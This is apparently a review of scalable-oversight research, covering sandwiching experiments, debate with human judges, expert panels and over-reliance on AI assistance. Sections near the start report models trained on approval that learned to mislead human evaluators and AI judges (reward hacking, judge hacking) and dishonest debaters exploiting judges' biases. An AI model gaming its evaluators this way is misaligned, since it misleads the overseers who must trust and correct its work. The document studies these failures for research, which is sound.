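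Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading conditions and for 90% of the programmers, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result. The evaluators also kept up their effort, with readers using their full three minutes both times and programmers spending slightly longer on the trained model's work. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

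None of these 45 people gave the feedback that trained the models, yet they shared the weaknesses that training had exploited in a reward model or a pair of simple tests. This suggests that a developer can't rely on new reviewers from the same population to catch the problem. A different population might do better. A senior engineer with a whole afternoon, for example, might have found many of the bugs. But the experiment did not compare evaluators of different ability or vary the time limits within a task, so we don't know.

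### What happens with AI judges

Experiments with AI judges are cheaper, so researchers can follow the overseer's errors throughout training. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge, which did not see the reference answers, accepted their solutions. In one solution the judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

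Across twelve pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. With the weakest judge from one model family, the accuracy of the larger of the two models fell from 61% to 43%, while the judge's acceptance rate rose from 78% to 99%. With the strongest judge from that family, the model's accuracy stayed at 61% and the acceptance rate rose from 66% to 78%. Directly rewarding correct answers raised this model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could improve.

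Judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training were generally fooled less, though size did not predict this well across model families. Wang scored each judge from 0 (fooled no more than at the start) to 1 (accepted every wrong answer). Judges of seven to eight billion parameters, from three families, scored between 0.37 and 0.85. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model on its own verdicts also fails, because its verdict on an answer it has been shown does not reliably indicate whether the answer is correct.

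Letting a second AI attack the answers helps somewhat. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the intended task, than training a single model directly on an AI judge's rewards. They still think debate training will by default lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. They also warn that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, so a person overseeing a superhuman AI may be fooled in quite different ways.

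### Irving's allowance for unknown errors

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, asks how a debate could stay safe when the overseer makes systematic errors and nobody knows where they are. Let *H(x)* be the overseer's answer to question *x*, and let μ be a probability distribution over questions. He assumes that the overseer is wrong on at most a fraction ε of them:

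P(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of the distribution. Whenever the overseer answers one of these questions during the debate, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes. When both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice wins only if she has an argument that survives every choice Bob could make.

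Suppose Alice's case for a dangerous dose depends on the overseer misreading certain test results. Those misreadings are among the overseer's errors, which make up at most ε of the distribution, so Bob can put them all in his set and correct them without having to prove that they were errors.

The drawback is that Bob can also overwrite correct answers. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, he can change up to ten answers. A true claim that depends on one answer will lose, but a claim with eleven lines of support will survive if each line is sufficient alone and no two share a question, because Bob can break only ten.

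Bob cannot list every possible question. Irving suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy, afresh each time, whether to overwrite a particular answer. The organisers can test the copy on random questions to check that it stays within its allowance. But the copy would need to have worked out most of its strategy in advance, which could be very hard. The rule's guarantees are also less clear when the debaters' abilities are limited.

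The choice of μ matters as much as the size of ε. μ could describe the questions people ordinarily face, such as those doctors ask in a clinic, or the questions skilled debaters put to the overseer. Suppose a cardiologist is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, perhaps those about a rare drug interaction, and right on the rest. If debaters draw half of their questions from that 1%, the cardiologist is wrong half the time.

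More generally, if debate makes no question more than *k* times as common as it ordinarily is, the error rate during debate is at most *k*ε. Here *k* is about 50 and the limit is 50%. A test on ordinary questions estimates ε but not *k*. Developers can record the questions that trained debaters ask, but Irving notes that a low error rate on those questions would still be an assumption.

### Can anyone measure the error rate?

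In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions put to the overseer have no reference answers. He also doubted that many useful arguments would survive. Suppose an infallible overseer can say whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them without exceeding his allowance. Alice would then win only if she could prove the answer without the overseer. The same could happen with the heart patient, since questions about one person's record are a tiny fraction of all medical questions.

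Irving answered the first objection with two suggestions. In some cases, a team with more expertise and time could produce better answers than the usual overseer, and comparing the two sets of answers would give some idea of ε if the organisers know μ. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debate stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He admitted that the second option "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by how large it can be while the debate remains useful. His reply did not address the computer program example.

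The first suggestion gives experts a role even where crowdworkers do most of the judging. A team of cardiologists could spend an hour on each of 300 randomly chosen questions that crowdworkers have already answered. If the crowdworkers' error rate were 1% or more, the team would have less than a 5% chance of finding no mistakes. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake. This method works only if the experts know the answers, because they would miss any mistake caused by a misconception they share with the crowdworkers.

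Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a person's error rate isn't fixed. It depends on their skill and the difficulty of the task, and rises when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness may produce mostly random mistakes, but manipulation pushes the person's judgments in a direction someone has chosen. An expert audit done in calm conditions might therefore understate the errors of an overseer who faces hundreds of persuasive answers a day.

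### Panels with different blind spots

A panel can shrink the area that an AI could exploit. Suppose each of three members is wrong on 1% of questions and their errors fall independently. A majority vote fails when at least two are wrong:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Suppose three overseers each judge 99% of questions correctly and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of questions. If all three are wrong on the same 1%, the majority is also wrong on 1%, so the second and third overseers add nothing. If half of each overseer's errors are shared by all three, the majority is wrong on about 0.5% of questions, almost all of them shared errors. Testing each overseer alone would show 99% accuracy in all three cases.

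In Irving's debate, the independent panel would cut the share of questions Bob can exploit from 1% to 0.03%, so more true claims would survive his attack. If debate makes no question more than 50 times as common as usual, the panel is wrong at most 1.5% of the time, compared with up to 50% for a single member. But a debater who could steer half of the questions into that 0.03% would still make the panel wrong half the time. Showing directly that the panel's error rate is this low would take about 10,000 expert-checked questions without a mistake.

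During training, the developer can send each answer to one of the three members at random instead of having them all vote on it. An answer that fools only one member is then approved about a third of the time. Members approve correct answers far more often, so training still favours those. The members should still vote on whether to approve a single dangerous action, because a random assignment has a one-in-three chance of sending it to the member it fools.

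Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for this kind of protection in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They use "judge hacking" to mean that an AI exploits a judge's beliefs, intuitions and biases. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), in which Carro, Mester and colleagues tested several kinds of jury, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and argue that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

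The argument requires that jurors not share the relevant biases and that robustness hold in the worst case, over every claim to which an adversary could steer the debate. Both conditions are demanding. A jury that does well on typical claims may still have a shared weakness that a trained debater would find. Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how diverse a jury must be, whether jurors should deliberate, how to use their confidence, and whether a jury should include both people and AIs.

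Diversity therefore has to be judged by how much people's mistakes differ, not by their ages or nationalities. A cardiologist, a pharmacist and a statistician might share fewer mistakes than three cardiologists, provided each can judge the answer correctly most of the time. The best evidence would come from testing possible members on answers that an AI has already learned to make convincing, and recording which answers fool more than one of them.

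### When the AI's output is research

Safety research is an especially difficult case because developers may use its results to decide whether to release a more capable AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research and people review their work. The paper gives four reasons to expect the agents' errors to be harder to catch than those of human researchers, even if the agents aren't secretly working against their developers.

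Training on human feedback creates optimisation pressure that makes research look correct to human judges, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer could correct this in seconds but might never check the file name. Long experience of finding human errors may help reviewers less than usual here.

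Some solutions for superhuman AI may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all, perhaps because they use unfamiliar concepts or patterns drawn from vast amounts of data. Even a reviewer the developer had chosen carefully could not find a mistake in such an argument.

The last reason is that the agents' outputs can be correlated, because the agents can share model weights, data and training methods. Suppose ten studies support a safety claim, each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the claim fails only if all ten are wrong. If the studies are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the risk could be as high as 10%. A reviewer who receives one study at a time might approve all ten without noticing the shared assumption. The paper adds that the volume of AI research makes such connections harder to spot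 and pressures reviewers to hurry.

Other sciences can often recover from a bad judgement because later experiments expose it, but an overconfident safety assessment might lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges carefully, giving them better interfaces and organising structured discussion would all improve the feedback, but probably not enough, because human judgement is fundamentally limited. To find out which methods improve it enough, they propose experiments on tasks that a domain expert can supervise easily but a non-expert cannot. Researchers could use the expert's evaluation as the reference answer to measure how much each method helps the non-expert.

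## Sandwiching experiments that measure AI-assisted lay people against experts

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching experiments in 2021, and researchers have run them since 2022. The AI model is better at the task than one group of people and worse than another, which gives the design its name. If help from the model lets the weaker group judge as well as the stronger one, developers can use crowdworkers where they would otherwise need experts.

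### Cotra's three roles

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes three roles. The experts have all the skill and knowledge needed to judge the work. The model probably has most of that knowledge too, but does not reliably use it as people want. The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some crucial skill or knowledge.

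The non-experts can question the model, retrain it or have copies of it debate each other. They cannot consult the experts or anything the experts have written. They stop when they are convinced the model is doing the task well. The experts then compare its work with that of a model trained under their supervision.

Cotra used medical advice as an example. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get the model to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or a textbook. They might, for example, accept only answers that the model gives consistently, with consistent reasons, however they phrase the question. Clinicians would then check how often the advice was sound.

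Without access to the experts, the non-experts must decide for themselves when to trust the model, as everyone would have to with a superhuman system. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods that work on the first attempt, on many tasks and with increasingly capable models, so that developers could eventually do without the experts.

A simple way to express the result is the share of the gap that assistance closes:

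share closed = (assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy) / (expert accuracy − unaided accuracy)

If crowdworkers are right 60% of the time alone and 70% with help, and experts are right 80% of the time, the help has closed half the gap.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by limiting participants to chatting with the model and by using answer keys instead of expert graders. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant from Anthropic, small by current standards. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited ten people, five for each of two tasks. Each person answered 100 multiple-choice questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it.

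One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. Participants could not search the web. The other used QuALITY, comprehension questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, while the model had the full text.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
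|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The votes of more confident participants count more. On both tasks, a person with the model did better than the person or the model alone. By the formula above, the model's help closed 55% of the gap between a single person and the experts on the exam questions and 63% on the reading task.

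No experts took part in the tests behind the last row of the table, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. The people who compiled the exam questions guessed that a committee of specialists would score 90%. The 93.5% comes from people who read the stories without a time limit, so the reading task compares hurried readers with unhurried ones. It suggests that AI can make up for a lack of time, which is a different problem from a lack of training.

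The table also leaves out two of the ten participants. Without the model, one of the five people on each task did far better than the other four, scoring 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the reading. Bowman and colleagues excluded both because a sandwiching experiment needs people who are worse than the model. They couldn't rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. Each scored at least as well alone as the other four did by voting with the model's help, although the three-point lead on the reading task could be luck. Screening crowdworkers for ability might therefore achieve as much as giving them an assistant.

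Assistance made people more confident as well as more accurate. Average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on the exam questions and from 38% to 75% on the reading questions. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted plausible but false claims from the model because they knew too little to check them.

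### Knowledge that the model lacked

The participants thought they had succeeded by cross-examining the model. They asked it for definitions before asking for an answer, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. If these techniques produced the gains, people might use them on stronger models too.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reexamined the conversations and found a pattern that doesn't fit this account. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People may have talked longer about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that cross-examination was useless. But we would expect it if people answered the questions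 they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

People can gain a lot from an AI without any skill at evaluating it, by deferring to it whenever they would otherwise guess. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Alone, they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55%. If the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer, deferring to it instead of guessing raises their score to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76%. These figures are close to the real ones for the exam questions.

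In this example, the team beats the model by 16 percentage points, the share of questions that the model gets wrong but the person can answer. If the model improves to 95%, the team scores 97% and its advantage shrinks to two points. If the model can answer every question the person can, the advantage disappears. Recchia and colleagues also conclude that the 2022 gains might not last as models acquire more complete knowledge.

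The reading task is more encouraging. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy there, and participants reported checking the model's claims by asking for a quotation and then finding it in the story. This works for claims about a text the overseer has, such as the heart patient's record, but checking a claim about how two drugs interact would require an outside source.

### People who knew little more than chance

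Recchia and colleagues then designed two experiments in which prior knowledge would help little. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI's answer was right exactly 75% of the time. The researchers told participants that the AI was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific each answered four questions, chatting with a language model for as long as they liked. The instructions taught them the cross-examination techniques from the 2022 study. Half of the participants also read an argument by the model for each of the two answers. Accuracy was 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by always accepting the model's original answer.

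The two opposing arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but people who read them did better on questions the model had got wrong. Promising a £6 bonus for a good questioning strategy had no detectable effect.

The model's original answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and 72 of them still reached the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. In 40, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that such questioning would work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

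Participants in this experiment also took reasoning tests, so the results bear on the trained adjudicator. Accuracy correlated weakly with numeracy (0.25) and with skill at judging syllogisms (0.15), and had no detectable correlation with two other reasoning tests. This is weak support for choosing judges by a general reasoning test. But each person answered only four questions, so luck largely determined their accuracy scores, which would hide a stronger relationship.

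The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. The researchers recruited 106 Upwork freelancers who had done well on a small version of the task, and paid them $17.50 for each of 48 questions. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer with its reasoning, gave a second estimate, and searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a third. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

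Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, so neither group beat the AI's 75%. The list may have been too poor to help, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to lead to useful research. More worryingly, people became more confident in the AI's answer after searching the web, even when that answer was wrong. This happened even among those who stood to earn $15 for every correct answer.

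Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer from GPT-4 usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks four and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more, although the error is in the fifth. A related tendency, automation bias, is to assume that a machine is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. An overseer can be affected without seeing the AI's answer if they can guess what it would be.

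Ten other people answered the same questions using web search but no AI answer. Their average was also 73%, but their scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 and 6 in the other two groups. Luck alone would give a spread of roughly 6 points over 48 questions. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer seems to have moved nearly everyone's score towards the AI's own accuracy, whatever their ability. If that is right, choosing a better overseer helps little unless the overseer forms a judgement before seeing the AI's. The group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, so this result needs a larger test.

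Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict performance in the main experiment. But this is weak evidence about experts, because few participants had such experience and most of the questions were outside any one person's field.

### When the model passes the experts

For a sandwiching experiment to work, experts must be clearly better than both the lay people and the model. GPQA, a set of 448 four-option questions by David Rein and colleagues, shows how large the gap between experts and non-experts can be. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions so that searching the web would help little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that other experts, who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field, answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% if one discounts questions the experts later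 recognised as flawed. Highly skilled non-experts answered 34% correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, after spending an average of more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access.

The hardest part of the set, GPQA Diamond, contains 198 questions that two independent experts answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on it when the set came out, which left experts plenty of room to grade the model. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page of current results from a company that tests AI models, now puts GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, or about seven questions short of a perfect score. Another tester's page, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), carries the label "archived" and lists eleven models above 93%. (The experts' 65% is for all 448 questions, so it isn't directly comparable with these scores.)

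Once a model is this far ahead, an expert can no longer grade it by answering the same questions. Suppose an expert is right on 74% of questions, a model is right on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. Only the model is right on 24.7% of questions, and only the expert is right on 3.7%, so when they disagree, the model is right nearly seven times as often as the expert. If the expert marked every answer that differed from their own as wrong, a perfect model would score 74%, and a model could score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the expert.

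Experimenters can still use a good answer key, as Bowman and colleagues did, but somebody has to produce it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) predicts that this will become increasingly difficult, and suggests that for some subjects, such as moral reasoning, there may be no good method even now. One alternative is to give the non-experts less information than the graders, for example by letting them read only a paper's abstract while the graders read the whole paper. The graders are then better informed than the non-experts, but not necessarily more capable than the model. Another is to use questions whose answers will be known later, such as how a share price will move over a year.

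Cotra suggested a further test for models that are better than every unaided human, in which experts and lay people get the same help. If the help makes expertise unnecessary, the two groups should train models that behave similarly. But the same assistant could still mislead both groups.

Experimenters can also keep the model less capable than the experts by using an older or weaker one, but the non-experts then practise on mistakes that a stronger model may no longer make. For example, many of the successes in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment depended on a model contradicting itself.

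### Who gains from AI help

AI help could make a person more accurate, or it could make the person and the AI together more accurate than the AI alone. Lay people have more to gain from the first because they start out less accurate. The second matters more for oversight, because a person who only repeats the AI's opinion adds nothing to it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an example of the first. Novices answered specialised biology questions and did computational tasks, with either internet access alone or internet access plus language models. The models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on a test of practical virology, and from 16.7% to 77.8% on one coding task. The assisted novices often came close to human experts or beat them. They sometimes also beat the models working alone, so in places they contributed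 something themselves. However, the study tested whether novices could produce answers, and someone can get a correct answer from an AI without being able to spot an incorrect one.

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied judging directly by having Prolific raters decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) called it "a kind of sandwich set up", with ordinary raters below an AI fact-checker and expert fact-checkers above it. The reference answer for each of the 1,918 sentences was the majority verdict of three people trained in fact-checking.

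The AI agreed with these verdicts 87.7% of the time. Individual raters without assistance agreed 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, about one in seven, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Lay people therefore improved the result even though they were less accurate than the AI overall. The researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the 89.3% may be slightly too high.

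They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's fact-check for the same 280 sentences. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters. The 45% is an estimate worked back from the other figures.

| What the raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
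| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last row shows over-reliance. Compared with people who had no help, those who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning did much better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Every group also showed some under-reliance, which means rejecting help that would have led to the right answer. The raters who saw only search results and quotations did best, because this help made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent over-reliance. A one-round debate between two AI fact-checks avoided it but didn't improve accuracy.

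In a further round, several raters judged each sentence using the search results and quotations, and their majority verdict was correct on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Combining these verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. Some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may account for part of the gain.

When the same pool of raters later judged the whole set again, individuals working without help scored 82.7%, up from 75.1% at the start. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing these more experienced raters the AI's verdict and its confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

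This fits the idea that AI help narrows the gap between weaker and stronger judges, though partly because the stronger ones stop benefiting. It also supports training overseers, since practice alone appears to have raised accuracy by almost eight points. But the study had no comparison group for practice, and the less able raters may have dropped out sooner.

The results for AI-written critiques are similar. Jain and colleagues report that in a 2024 study, CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in AI-written code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Recchia and colleagues summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It found that people and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but usually did worse than the AI alone when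 the AI was better.

This evidence suggests that a person's value as an overseer depends on whether they judge the cases they receive better than the AI does. A cardiologist who is still better at some kinds of case is worth pairing with the AI on those cases. A crowdworker who is worse at everything will probably make the pair less accurate than the AI alone, however much the crowdworker's own accuracy improves. Lay people can still be useful on some cases, since Jain and colleagues' lay raters were better than the AI on one case in seven.

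Experts do not always use AI well. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosbach and colleagues that found confirmation bias when AI was introduced into computational pathology, the computer-aided analysis of tissue samples. In a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues, experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The tools have improved greatly since then, and the study measured speed, but it shows that AI assistance can hinder specialists too. To compare experts and lay people directly, researchers could give cardiologists and crowdworkers the same assistant and count how many of its mistakes each group catches.

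### Helping non-experts say what they want

Sometimes only a non-expert knows the right answer, but they cannot express it. Someone who asks an AI for a recipe-sharing website may have clear preferences about how it should work without knowing which decisions a developer needs from them. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tried to draw out those preferences before the AI built anything.

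Their system divides the project into a tree of small decisions and asks about them one at a time. The user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". The system updates the remaining questions after each decision, then writes a requirements document like those professional teams use. The researchers scored each document by the share of the user's intended requirements that it satisfied. With GPT-5 writing the documents, the average score was 67.0%, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation and 48.1% from a coding agent that asked no questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 55.4%, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation.

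In these comparisons, a language model, DeepSeek-R1, simulated the non-expert user in all 37 test cases, and another model graded the documents in place of an expert. While answering questions, DeepSeek-R1 had access to the user's "true intent", a full requirements document that a language model had written based on a real website. A real customer may not have decided what should happen when a user deletes a recipe, and may give a different answer the next day. Zhou, Xi and colleagues checked their simulator against some real conversations and hired one non-expert to work through ten cases. The documents improved as this person answered more questions, but a single person can't show how much non-experts differ.

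The researchers also trained the questioning system to avoid questions that the simulated user answered with "don't care". In one set-up this raised the average score only from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding a reward from an AI evaluator that knew the intended requirements raised it to 55.9%. The small gain from the user's reactions alone is unsurprising, because a user may care about questions that do little to settle the design and dismiss questions that only a developer would recognise as important.

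## Debate experiments with a single human judge

In most sandwiching experiments, a layperson works with one AI and has to spot its mistakes alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which a second AI tries to expose the first one's mistakes.

### How a judge could decide without knowing the subject

An AI's case for halving the heart patient's dose might rest on 64 claims, exactly one of which is false. The opposing AI points to the half that contains the false claim, the first AI defends that half, and the opposing AI then divides the remaining claims in the same way. After six rounds only one claim is left, perhaps that the patient's latest kidney test was normal. The judge can check it by reading one line of the record.

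The debaters supply the medical knowledge. The judge has to follow the exchange, notice when a debater dodges a question, and decide whether the evidence supports a narrow claim. A trained adjudicator should have these skills, but a cardiologist may not. If debate works as intended, developers should choose judges for their skill at weighing arguments, and medical training would add little.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also proved a mathematical result about debate in which the judge is a computer program that can do only a modest amount of calculation. When two players with unlimited computing power debate, the program can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems apparently far too hard for it alone. An honest player with unlimited computing power can always find the mistake in a false argument, but real debaters sometimes can't.

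Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or person argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%.

### OpenAI's physics debates

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 with human debaters. The team first planned to show short written debates to many Mechanical Turk workers, but moved away from this partly because they feared that even workers screened for being smart would rush. They switched to stronger judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

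The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team's target was for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

Ambiguous language often misled the judges. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and water spills over the edge of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and the air together, whose displacement does not. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning supported the step being challenged. Debaters had only a few hundred characters each, and the honest debater could not reliably explain the trick to the judge.

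The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an earlier copy of the opponent that doesn't know what has been said since. The opponent must then stick to one meaning or risk a visible contradiction. AI systems can be copied this way, and the human debaters approximated it by agreeing to replay a debate from an earlier point.

Cross-examination did not solve a second problem, which Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update* in December 2020. A dishonest debater can build a long argument out of plausible claims, each about as likely to be true as false even if the conclusion is false. The argument almost certainly contains a mistake, but neither debater knows where, so the honest one can't say which part to examine. Barnes had a similar problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument based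 on fluid pressure was wrong, because it seemed to allow a perpetual motion machine, but she couldn't find the flaw.

Judges can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Two honest physics arguments had reached about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. If a conclusion needs 30 independent claims and the judge thinks each is 96% likely to be true, the conclusion has only a 29% chance of being right. At 99% per claim, the chance is 74%. Barnes and Christiano found that a judge often needed at least 99% confidence in single claims to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. According to Carro and colleagues, a newer procedure, prover–estimator debate, aims to reduce the problem.

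The best argument for keeping the domain expert as judge is that a lay judge may need a much longer argument to reach the same answer. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer when they could not, in a reasonable time, write out an argument that a lay person could check step by step. The experts' confidence may rest on specialised concepts and on intuition from many earlier cases. A cardiologist who shares those concepts could accept a short argument where an adjudicator without them would need hundreds of steps.

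### Judges who could skim the story

The next experiments used QuALITY, the set of questions about short stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had scored at least 90% on a short reading test. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each right answer, which came to about $16.40 an hour for someone who was right 65% of the time.

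Every judge had 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. In some rounds they also saw quotations supporting each of two answers, and in others they saw the quotations and a short argument for each answer. Freelance writers who had read the story wrote the arguments and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments, so the quotations helped but adding arguments did not. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more quotations, whether or not the answer was correct.

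These arguments did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also recruited stronger judges. They hired 32 of 144 applicants on Upwork, choosing people who wrote well and preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors, then kept the 16 who were most accurate in a pilot. These judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could abstain. They gained up to 60 cents for a confident right answer and lost up to 60 cents for a confident wrong one.

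Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that judges would earn more on average by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. The arguments again made no significant difference.

These 16 people were closer to trained adjudicators than the Mechanical Turk workers were, so poor judges are unlikely to be the main reason debate failed. It more likely failed because the arguments added little once judges had the story and the best quotations from it. Some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were also matters of interpretation, and either answer was defensible.

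### Practised judges who could not see the story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same questions but hid the story from the judge. Debaters could read the whole story and show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

Nineteen people took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debating team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. They learned the right answer after every debate, so they could adjust their approach. The university paid them by the hour whatever their results, but ranked judges on this score:

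score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge loses 0.15 points for giving the correct answer 90% and 6.64 for giving it 1%, so overstating confidence in a wrong answer is heavily penalized. The small penalty per round discourages judges from continuing until they have seen most of the story.

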